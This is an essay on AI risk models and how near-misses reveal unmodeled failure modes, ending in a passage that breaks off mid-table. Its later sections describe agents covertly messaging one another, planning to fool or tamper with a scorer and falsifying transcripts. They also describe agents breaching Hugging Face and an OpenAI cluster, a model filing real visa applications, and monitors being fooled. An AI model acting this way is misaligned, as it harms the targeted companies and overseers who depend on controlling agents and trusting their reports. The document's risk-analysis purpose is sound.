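# AI near-misses that reveal failure modes missing from the risk model

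## What an AI risk model represents and what it can leave out

A risk model is a list of the ways a catastrophe could happen, with a probability for each and rules for combining them. Engineers first built such models for nuclear reactors and aircraft in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers have recently begun to build them for artificial intelligence, where the catastrophes include large cyberattacks, biological weapons made with AI help, and AI systems that escape human control. Each entry is a pathway, a chain of events from a first cause to a catastrophe. The modeled risk is the probability of catastrophe from the listed pathways, while the total risk also includes causes that aren't listed.

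People care about total risk but have to make decisions using modeled risk, which counts only the failure modes listed in the model. A developer or regulator may set a risk ceiling, the highest total probability of catastrophe it will accept over a stated period, and compare the model's output with it. If the model leaves out an important failure mode, a system can pass even though its total risk is above the ceiling.

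A near-miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have led to serious harm had circumstances differed. Some near-misses follow a pathway that the risk model already contains, and the analyst can respond by changing that pathway's probability. Occasionally, a near-miss reveals a missing mechanism, a way of failing that no pathway in the model represents. The analyst cannot account for an unmodeled near-miss like this by changing the model's existing numbers.

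### Trees and networks

Most risk models take one of three forms. The first is a fault tree, in which the analyst names an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and works backward to the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. Logic gates connect these events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if any of them does. The analyst can then use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the top event, and to calculate its probability from the probabilities of the individual events.

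An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a pipe break that drains a reactor's coolant, and branches at each safety system or operator action that could succeed or fail. Each route through the branches is one accident sequence, and multiplying the probabilities along the route gives the probability of that sequence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees.

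In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Shared causes are easy to represent because one node, such as an attacker's skill, can influence several steps of an attack. An observation at one node can also change the probabilities at others. However, a standard network cannot contain feedback loops, and its tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which form of model suits which class of AI risk.

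Whichever form of model analysts pick, they can assign a probability only to an event that someone has included. Safety engineers have methods for deciding what to include. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system, then ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. These methods work best when the system has a settled design to deviate from, which a general-purpose AI system hardly has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem that existing techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. Published catalogues of AI risks help analysts find risks they would otherwise miss, but the paper repeats a warning from earlier work that a catalogue can also give a misleading sense of completeness.

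### An invented example

A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The developer, the pathways and all the numbers in it are invented.

| Pathway (invented) | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1. A criminal group uses the AI system to help make a biological weapon | 2 in 10,000 |
| 2. An AI agent leaves its test environment and attacks outside systems | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3. Thieves steal the AI system and run it without its safeguards | 1 in 10,000 |
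| Modeled risk | 4 in 10,000 |
| Risk ceiling | 10 in 10,000 |

Adding the three probabilities gives 0.0004, which is an approximation. If the pathways are independent, the exact chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.00039995. The difference is negligible because the probabilities are so small.

In the second pathway, an AI agent, a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, reaches outside systems. The model uses an AND gate here because two safeguards must both fail: the barrier that seals off the test environment and the monitor that should shut down any agent that gets through. The developer has tested the safeguards against one agent at a time and gives each a 1 in 100 chance of failing during the year. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. To simplify the calculation, the developer assumes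 that an agent will try to get out and that any attack that begins will end in catastrophe.

On these figures the developer is well under its ceiling, with 6 in 10,000 to spare.

### How one current method works

Real models are much larger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure that was developed by modeling AI-assisted cyberattacks and is also intended for risks from biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

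The team begins by choosing scenarios. An attack has an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack), and the team uses an existing classification for each. For actors, it uses a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining the three classifications gives 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model, so the team keeps combinations that are common in historical data and drops implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defense target. It also favors scenarios where AI would help attackers most, and includes a few with novel aspects.

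The second step breaks each remaining scenario into four factors: how many actors attempt such an attack, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The team breaks down the probability of success in the most detail, splitting it into stages, much as in a fault tree, until an expert can put a number on each stage. This added detail can make the model less complete. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that spelling out specific routes "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might have allowed for, without listing them, in a single overall guess.

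Third, the team estimates a baseline, which is the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI, from historical frequencies and case studies. To check the process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is weak evidence that expert review catches wrong numbers, since only one reviewer was tested. Deleting a stage to see whether the expert noticed would have been a more relevant test for missing mechanisms, but the team did not do this.

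Fourth, the team picks measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Reports of real incidents could also serve as indicators, but the team judged them too scarce for quantitative work.

In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark scores into probabilities. For each parameter, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They might estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had access to an AI system and this were the hardest task the system could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. One risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work, so the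 team also tried using language models to simulate the experts.

The last step combines everything. The team fits a probability distribution to the estimates for each parameter, draws one value from each distribution at random, computes the result, and repeats the procedure many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a spread of outcomes, from which the team can state, for instance, the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. Inside the simulation sit the same AND and OR gates as in the invented example. For a path with k stages that must all succeed,

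P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and for a scenario with K alternative, independent paths,

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_K).

The textbook version of the OR gate has one more ingredient, a "leak" term for causes that the modeler has not drawn. With a leak of λ, the second formula becomes

P(success) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_K)

so that even if defenders block every listed path, a probability of λ remains. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that the term is important and that they do not claim to have included every path. The consequence is easy to miss. With λ at zero, blocking all the listed paths brings the computed probability to exactly zero, as though nothing else could happen.

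They also concede that their method of choosing scenarios favors historically common ones. As an example of what it might miss, they describe a new actor (an AI agent) attacking a new target (autonomous vehicles) by a new vector (AI worms). In December 2025, they defended the method by arguing that such novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small share of the total risk over the next twelve months. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so attacks by AI agents are no longer hypothetical. A single attack doesn't establish what share of the total risk comes from novel scenarios.

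### Doubting the numbers, the structure and the list

There are several different things to doubt in a figure like 4 in 10,000, and they call for different remedies.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model whose structure is assumed to be correct. For example, the barrier around the test environment might fail with probability 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 100. The probability of the second pathway would then rise to 2 in 10,000 and the modeled risk to 5 in 10,000, which is still half the ceiling. More testing of the barrier would reduce this uncertainty.

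Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's pathways, its variables and the links between them. The developer multiplied the two failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failure of one safeguard does not make the failure of the other more likely. If it does, the model lacks a link, and estimating the two probabilities more precisely will not add it. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form forty-five. They add that most current AI risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified.

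Completeness is the share of the total risk that the modeled pathways account for. If the three pathways account for 80 percent of the total risk, the total is 5 in 10,000. If they account for 40 percent, it is 10 in 10,000 and the developer has reached its ceiling. So when this developer claims to be under the ceiling, it is also claiming, probably without having thought about it, that its list covers more than 40 percent of the total risk.

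The division comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments of nuclear plants. Its "model uncertainty" is roughly what structural uncertainty means here. Model and completeness uncertainty overlap even in the NRC's guidance, where an accident sequence left out of the model counts as model uncertainty. Likewise, a missing mechanism is both a flaw in the structure and a reason the list is incomplete.

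The NRC offers guidance on only one aspect of completeness, which it calls missing scope, and recommends a conservative or bounding analysis to address it. For example, an analyst who knows that a model leaves out earthquakes can make a pessimistic estimate of the earthquake risk and check whether the conclusion still holds. Because this method depends on knowing what the model omits, it can't address omissions that nobody has noticed.

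Error bars don't account for risks the model leaves out. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, all the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about parameters, so the resulting range can be narrow and properly computed even when the model omits half of the total risk.

### Estimates that may be only lower bounds

Nobody has measured how complete current AI risk models are, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. The best available evidence is professional opinion. Jackson and colleagues convened 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, and report that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. The range of possible scenarios is vast, each team models a narrow subset, and there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established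 classifications of attacks, and it is worse for loss of control, where there are few historical cases to learn from.

This judgment comes from one workshop, and several of the people who wrote it up also build such models. They know the weaknesses of their own work, but they may also have an interest in stressing them, since they would be the ones funded to fix them. Leaving out a pathway can only lower the figure, but the modeled risk is a true lower bound only if the estimates for the listed pathways are not too high, and cautious experts sometimes overestimate. In the invented example, if the real figure for the first pathway were 1 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, and an unlisted mechanism added another 1 in 10,000, the total would still equal the developer's figure.

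Jackson and colleagues consider lower-bound risk estimates valuable for finding the dominant pathways and comparing safeguards. Such estimates are much less suited to setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe, because those uses depend on how high the risk could be. Comparing the modeled risk with a risk ceiling has the same problem.

On paper, AI companies mostly do not search for dangers outside their lists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming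 (having testers try to provoke harmful behavior) might turn up new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them. All twelve also scored 10 percent or less on using red-teaming results to update their risk models, so a new risk found in testing would not necessarily be added to the list.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more than it publishes. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the reviewers did not credit it because it was absent from the company's framework. The review also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since revised again. The main changes that Anthropic listed for version 3.2, in April, strengthen outside review. The Long-Term Benefit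 Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, may now request external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers. An outside reviewer might well spot a missing pathway, but this is not a standing process for finding one. The review is therefore good evidence of what companies had promised in 2025, but weaker evidence about the end of 2026. In April 2026, a survey of the field by Ziosi and colleagues still listed identifying events with no historical precedent among the open problems.

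### What counts as a near-miss

If companies are not committed to looking for missing mechanisms, near-misses become one of the main ways to learn about them. Jackson and colleagues note that AI near-misses are not well documented. The US government has begun to change that with definitions issued in October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

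NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" or SI agents. They define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in such an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

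*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Hoefer considers this very like a control incident. That seems right, because the model crossed the boundary of its task, and the definition of a control incident applies whether or not anyone outside is affected. The same event is at most a near-miss when measured against a catastrophe.

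The federal term is narrower than the one a risk modeler needs. The agencies measure closeness to a breach of control, whereas a risk model ends in catastrophe. The agencies also leave out actions that an adversary directs, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads, although a risk model ought to include them. And a "reasonably foreseeable" risk is one that somebody could have listed beforehand. Nobody may have been able to foresee the danger in an unmodeled near-miss, and such an event meets the federal definition only if the risk was imminent. The wider sense of the term, an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm in different circumstances, is the useful one for a risk model.

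The agencies expect near-misses to reveal gaps in controls and procedures, but near-misses can also reveal gaps in the list of pathways. Suppose the invented developer runs many copies of one agent, each sealed in its own test environment. An engineer discovers that the copies have been leaving one another notes in a shared store of software files and using them to divide up the work of altering the company's own code, a change that no single copy could have made. The engineer stops the run before the altered code reaches any customer. The event fits none of the three pathways, because no agent has left its test environment, no thief has taken the system and no criminal group is involved. The modeled risk the next day is therefore still 4 in 10,000.

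## How to tell a missing mechanism from a wrong number

The invented developer's analysts have to decide whether the notes between copies mean that their model gives an existing pathway too low a probability or that it lacks a pathway. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* draws the same distinction for spacecraft, where the failure mechanisms at work may differ "in frequency or type" from those in the risk models. A four-step test can separate the two cases, both for invented incidents and for real ones such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

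1. Write the incident as a sequence of events: the cause, each safeguard that worked or failed, and whatever stopped it.
2. Ask whether any pathway in the risk model contains that sequence.
3. If one does, ask whether some plausible setting of its numbers makes the incident likely. If so, a number was wrong.
4. If no pathway contains the sequence, or no plausible setting works, ask whether the repair needs a new event, a new link between events, or a new variable.

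### Working through the steps

For the first step, analysts need to know how the incident happened as well as what happened. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes three working sessions between 2007 and 2009 in which engineers reviewed more than 150 faults on the Space Shuttle. For each fault, they tried to identify the physical mechanism, then asked where else it could operate and how severe it could become. When the records did not reveal a mechanism, the engineers could sometimes still name the failure they feared, but they had no basis for asking where else it might occur. In the invented case, "unauthorized code change" would not be enough detail. The sequence of events must also include the shared file store, the notes and the engineer who stopped the run.

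Nuclear analysts do something close to the second step whenever they run an incident through a risk model. Smith, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation*, call this an event evaluation. Under the 2017 edition of NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events*, the analyst sets the probability of the initiating event that occurred to 1 and the probabilities of the others to 0, and marks the components that failed as failed. Components that worked keep their usual failure probabilities, because they might not work next time. The result is the probability that such an incident would end in core damage. The analyst needs an entry in the model for each thing that went wrong. The invented developer's risk model has no entry for a note passed between copies, so its analysts can't mark that event as having occurred.

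A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody thought of the danger. To save computing time, the software drops very improbable combinations of failures, and NRC considers a cutoff of about 1 in 100 billion generally sufficient. A sequence can therefore be in the model but absent from its output, and the analyst may need to solve the model again with a lower cutoff to see it. Maggio and colleagues found a scenario that was absent from the Shuttle's risk model itself, because its builders had considered it and screened it out as too improbable. Restoring it would change the model's structure, but if the builders made a mistake, it was in estimating the probability.

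In the third step, a number may have to change a great deal even if the model's structure is correct. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a model has an entry for a shared cause that stops two pumps from starting, with a probability of 7.5 in 100,000. One pump then fails to start during a test. If the analyst cannot rule out a shared cause, the entry's probability rises to 2.5 in 100, more than 300 times higher. Smith and colleagues add that shared and independent failures are hard to tell apart in practice, and advise analysts to assume a shared cause by default. The invented developer could not make this adjustment for its barrier and monitor, because its model has no entry for a shared cause.

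The fourth step sorts the possible repairs.

| Repair | When the model needs it | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| New event | Something happened for which the model has no entry | Agents alter the company's code without leaving their test environments |
| New link | One event makes another more likely, but the model treats them as independent | An attempt by one copy makes attempts by other copies more likely |
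| New variable | A condition affects several probabilities, but the model does not include it | The number of copies that can reach the same file store |

This incident needs all three. NRC makes similar improvements to its models after reviewing incidents, such as adding interactions between failures with a common cause and including support systems. The current edition of its handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), draws on analyses of more than 900 precursors (events that could have led to core damage) and still warns that unusual events may require new methods.

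### The predictive check

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, describes a statistical version of the third step. He distinguishes estimation, in which the analyst assumes the model is right and works out its numbers, from criticism, in which the analyst asks whether the data could plausibly have come from that model. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, handles estimation, but it cannot repair a model by itself because it only moves probability among possibilities the model already contains.

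Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend criticizing a model by simulation. The analyst fits the model to the data, uses it to generate many artificial data sets of the same size, and looks at whether the real data resemble them. The artificial data follow the predictive distribution

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where y is the real data, y_rep is an artificial data set, θ stands for the model's unknown numbers, and p(θ | y) gives the probabilities of those numbers after fitting. The analyst then picks a test statistic T, which summarizes some feature of the data in a single number, and calculates the predictive p-value:

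p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

This is the probability that the fitted model would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose the invented developer has run its agent 40 times, with ten copies in each run, for a total of 400 copies. Four copies have tried to alter the company's code, all in the same run. A simple statistical model gives every copy the same chance of trying, independently of the others. The best estimate of that chance is 4 in 400, or 1 in 100, and treating that estimate as exact keeps the arithmetic short.

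First let T be the total number of attempts. Under the model, the probability of four or more is about 57 percent, so nothing looks wrong. Now let T be the largest number of attempts in any one run. The probability of four or more in a given run is about 2 in a million, and the probability of this happening in at least one of 40 runs is about 8 in 100,000. A full calculation, averaging over all the chances that are plausible given the data, would raise the p-value to a few in 10,000, which is still very low.

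Changing the model's estimate of how often a copy tries doesn't explain the result. If each copy had a 1 in 10 chance of trying, there would be about a 40 percent probability of four or more attempts in at least one run, but the developer should then have seen about 40 attempts in total instead of four. No single value fits both the cluster in one run and the low total, so the fault probably lies in the model's structure.

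The total was a poor test because the developer had used it to estimate the chance. Some Bayesian statisticians object to these checks on similar grounds, arguing that they use the data twice and so have little power to detect a bad model. Gelman answers in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that such a result merely identifies a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically. The total fits that description, so much depends on the choice of T. Gelman and Shalizi advise choosing a statistic sensitive to the particular error that would spoil the conclusion. For a developer worried about copies acting together, that means looking at clusters.

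A low p-value shows that the model fits badly, but not why. A cluster of four attempts could come from notes in a shared store or from a badly worded instruction given to all ten copies in that run. In an example from Box, an analyst expects a success rate of about 0.2, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then sees eight successes in ten new trials. The p-value is 0.0013, and it would be the same whether the expected rate was wrong or the trials influenced one another. Theimer (2022), in *Bayesian Model Checking*, a guide for people who test government systems, warns that rejecting a model "does not suggest a solution".

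The pattern of the misfit between a model and the data sometimes shows whether the model is missing a mechanism or just has a wrong number. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of US elections in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. When the researchers graphed the data against the model, they saw that it did not fit, so they let the effect differ from state to state. They found that rich and poor voters were much further apart in poor states than in rich ones. Gelman and Shalizi also argue that researchers can reject a model before they have a replacement, as physicists knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

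A predictive check is possible only for something the model can simulate. The developer's three-pathway risk model has no variable for notes between copies, so analysts can't compare its predictions with the notes the engineer found. The check worked here only because the developer was already counting attempts to alter code. For an odd incident that affects none of the developer's usual measurements, analysts have to rely on comparing sequences.

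### The problem of grain

Whether an incident fits a pathway in the risk model depends on how broadly the analyst describes both. Almost any incident with a misbehaving agent fits an entry called "loss of control", so an analyst using entries that broad will rarely find a missing mechanism. If the analyst instead describes each incident down to its date and the name of the file store involved, no pathway will contain it and every incident will count as new.

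*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an incident at the South Texas Project in December 1995. An electrical fault shut down a reactor, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom. Engineers traced the problem to fuel assemblies that had become prone to buckling after exposure to radiation. Wortman and Kee say that risk models assign probabilities to functional failures, each of which is a collection of failure modes, "including any unexpected ones". They also say that nobody can include unanticipated failure modes in a quantitative assessment. These statements can both be true because a model can list "a control rod fails to insert fully" without listing "a fuel assembly buckles".

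Very broad categories also make the predictive check useless. In one of Theimer's examples, the analyst starts with no opinion about the success rate, which makes every possible number of successes equally likely. The p-value is then always 1, so no result can count against the model.

One reply is that a category represents an incident only if it gave the incident a probability and implied a safeguard against it. A bare heading like "loss of control" fails this test because it implies no particular safeguard. The invented developer's second pathway does better because it has a barrier and a monitor, but neither would stop copies that stay inside and cooperate through a file store, so the pathway does not represent the notes incident.

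South Texas is harder to classify because the answer depends on the safeguard. The reactor had enough spare margin to stay safely shut down with the rods slightly out of place, whatever had stopped them, so "a rod fails to insert fully" was an adequate description for that safeguard. But engineers had also tested the rods after the last refueling, by timing each one's fall until it began to brake. The rods passed because the buckling only caused trouble after braking began, which made it a new mechanism for the test.

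The reply therefore needs amending. The safeguard must be one that would work against the incident in question, since "switch everything off" follows from any category. The probability must also come from evidence that bears on the mechanism, and data from straight fuel assemblies are weak evidence about buckled ones. Even so, the safeguard requirement is too strict as a definition, because it would count a danger as missing when the model lists it with a sensible probability but nobody knows how to prevent it.

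To decide how broad a category should be, analysts can group two incidents together if the same safeguards would stop both about equally well, and separate them otherwise. Under this rule, the date and the name of the file store don't affect the category because they make no difference to any safeguard, but the use of notes does because it gets around the barrier. Analysts may still disagree about what counts as "about equally well", and a category can be narrow enough for one safeguard and too broad for another.

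### Hindsight and a record of exclusions

Analysts apply the test after an incident, when they already know what happened, so they are exposed to hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* divides this bias into three parts: people misremember what they predicted, feel that the outcome was bound to happen, and believe that they could have foreseen it. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that safety experts often see the bias as an obstacle to learning from accidents. In *Investigators are human too*, participants judging patient-safety incidents rated them about 4 out of 5 for avoidability, however severe the outcome. The study suggests that hindsight bias may be the reason, but the incidents may simply have been avoidable.

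Hindsight makes reviewers of a risk model more likely to conclude that a number was wrong. Once they know about the notes, they can easily convince themselves that "an AI agent leaves its test environment" was always meant to cover messages as well as agents. The developer may have a motive to conclude instead that a mechanism was missing, because it is harder to blame anyone for a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

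Reviewers can test for hindsight bias by varying how a case ends. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident (*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, 2022). A developer could do something similar by giving outside analysts the pre-incident risk model and several incident reports, only one of them real, and asking which pathway each report belongs to.

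A more direct remedy is to write down, before any incident, what the model rules out. Leong (2018), in *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment*, found that safety assessments tend to ignore unknown uncertainties and that the people responsible rarely keep good track of known ones. Leong proposes identifying, documenting and tracking uncertainties throughout a system's life. A record of exclusions would apply the same discipline to the things that the modelers treat as impossible or negligible. The invented developer might have written:

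- Copies of an agent cannot pass messages between test environments.
- An attempt by one copy to break the rules does not make attempts by other copies more likely.
- An agent cannot cause serious harm without leaving its test environment.

The notes incident directly contradicts the first two and casts serious doubt on the third. With a dated record, the analysts would not have to rely on their memory of what the second pathway meant. They should also record scenarios they considered and screened out, with reasons, so that a later reader can tell a rejected scenario from one nobody imagined. Maggio and colleagues report that during the Shuttle reviews, some participants treated the absence of a hazard analysis as evidence that a failure was unlikely to have severe consequences, when it could equally have meant that nobody had appreciated the danger.

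People can record only the exclusions they are aware of making, and the developer might never have thought to write the sentence about messages. The developer can partly make up for this by adding one general entry: "Every catastrophe will follow one of the three listed pathways." A near-miss heading for catastrophe by another route contradicts that entry, even if nobody had thought of that route.

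## What the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed

In July 2026, something similar to the invented example of agents leaving one another notes in a shared file store happened on a far larger scale. AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages and then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The agents breached the security of two companies, but the event was still a near-miss because it fell short of a catastrophe. Whether it revealed a mechanism missing from the risk model depends on what experts had expected beforehand.

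### The assessment made before the attack

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a good record of those expectations. METR is a research group that evaluates advanced AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

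METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes what it found:

- **Means:** Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling an adversary.
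- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. Because the models had to reason in words on hard tasks, METR thought they would find it very hard to do the same.

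METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provided part of the evidence on motive. In June 2026 it listed 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". The catalogue can't show how common such behavior is, since it depends largely on what companies notice and choose to publish.

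METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. The four companies could redact information or withdraw without anyone being told, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

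METR did consider more than one agent. Its definition of a rogue deployment covers a set of agents, and according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, its report warned of "collusion" between AI monitors and the agents they watch. But companies connect monitors to agents on purpose, while the agents in July were not supposed to be connected at all. The incident catalogue rates each case for overreach and deception, but neither rating records whether other agents helped.

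### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a specific weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198.

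The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It let them install software from a shared internal repository. Agents that were stuck searched the repository for another way to pass, noticed traces of other agents, and started leaving messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

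Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts (the records of what each agent did) and reject any flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. One agent with a large computing budget handed out work to the rest, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received assignments that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, and by July 13 some were signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. The coordination was often poor, as when one agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

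On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The next day, agents combined them with previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

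The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and they could have passed on the first day by submitting the flag.

Agents had also used an earlier message board. OpenAI dates the earliest note to May 12, when an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents using the repository as an improvised message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which happened to erase the messages. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents were communicating again the next day. Those leading the response had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered.

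The events of May and June were therefore themselves unmodeled near-misses. Anyone who had compared them with a risk model that assumed agents were isolated could have found the gap at least two weeks before the attack.

### How much the investigators could establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators agreed to cover events only through July 13, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

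The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and believe these capture a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. Most were far too long to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The AI analysts made errors that people took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR says it can't rule out that the AI analysts misled it deliberately.

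These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board and is fairly reliable. The motives are less reliable because they come from AI classifications that nobody had time to check in detail. The figure for falsified transcripts is more reliable than the motives but less reliable than the message count. An automated search found clear evidence of falsification in 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, but it missed some known cases. All the falsifications that the investigators saw were obvious, small-scale tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to find.

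### Sorting five surprises

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things that the evidence had shown to be wrong or unexpected. They are a useful test because Cotra studies AI risk professionally and already knew what OpenAI had announced when she began investigating. The last column of the table shows how each surprise compares with a risk model that treats every agent's run as separate, which OpenAI's test setup was meant to guarantee.

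| Surprise | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
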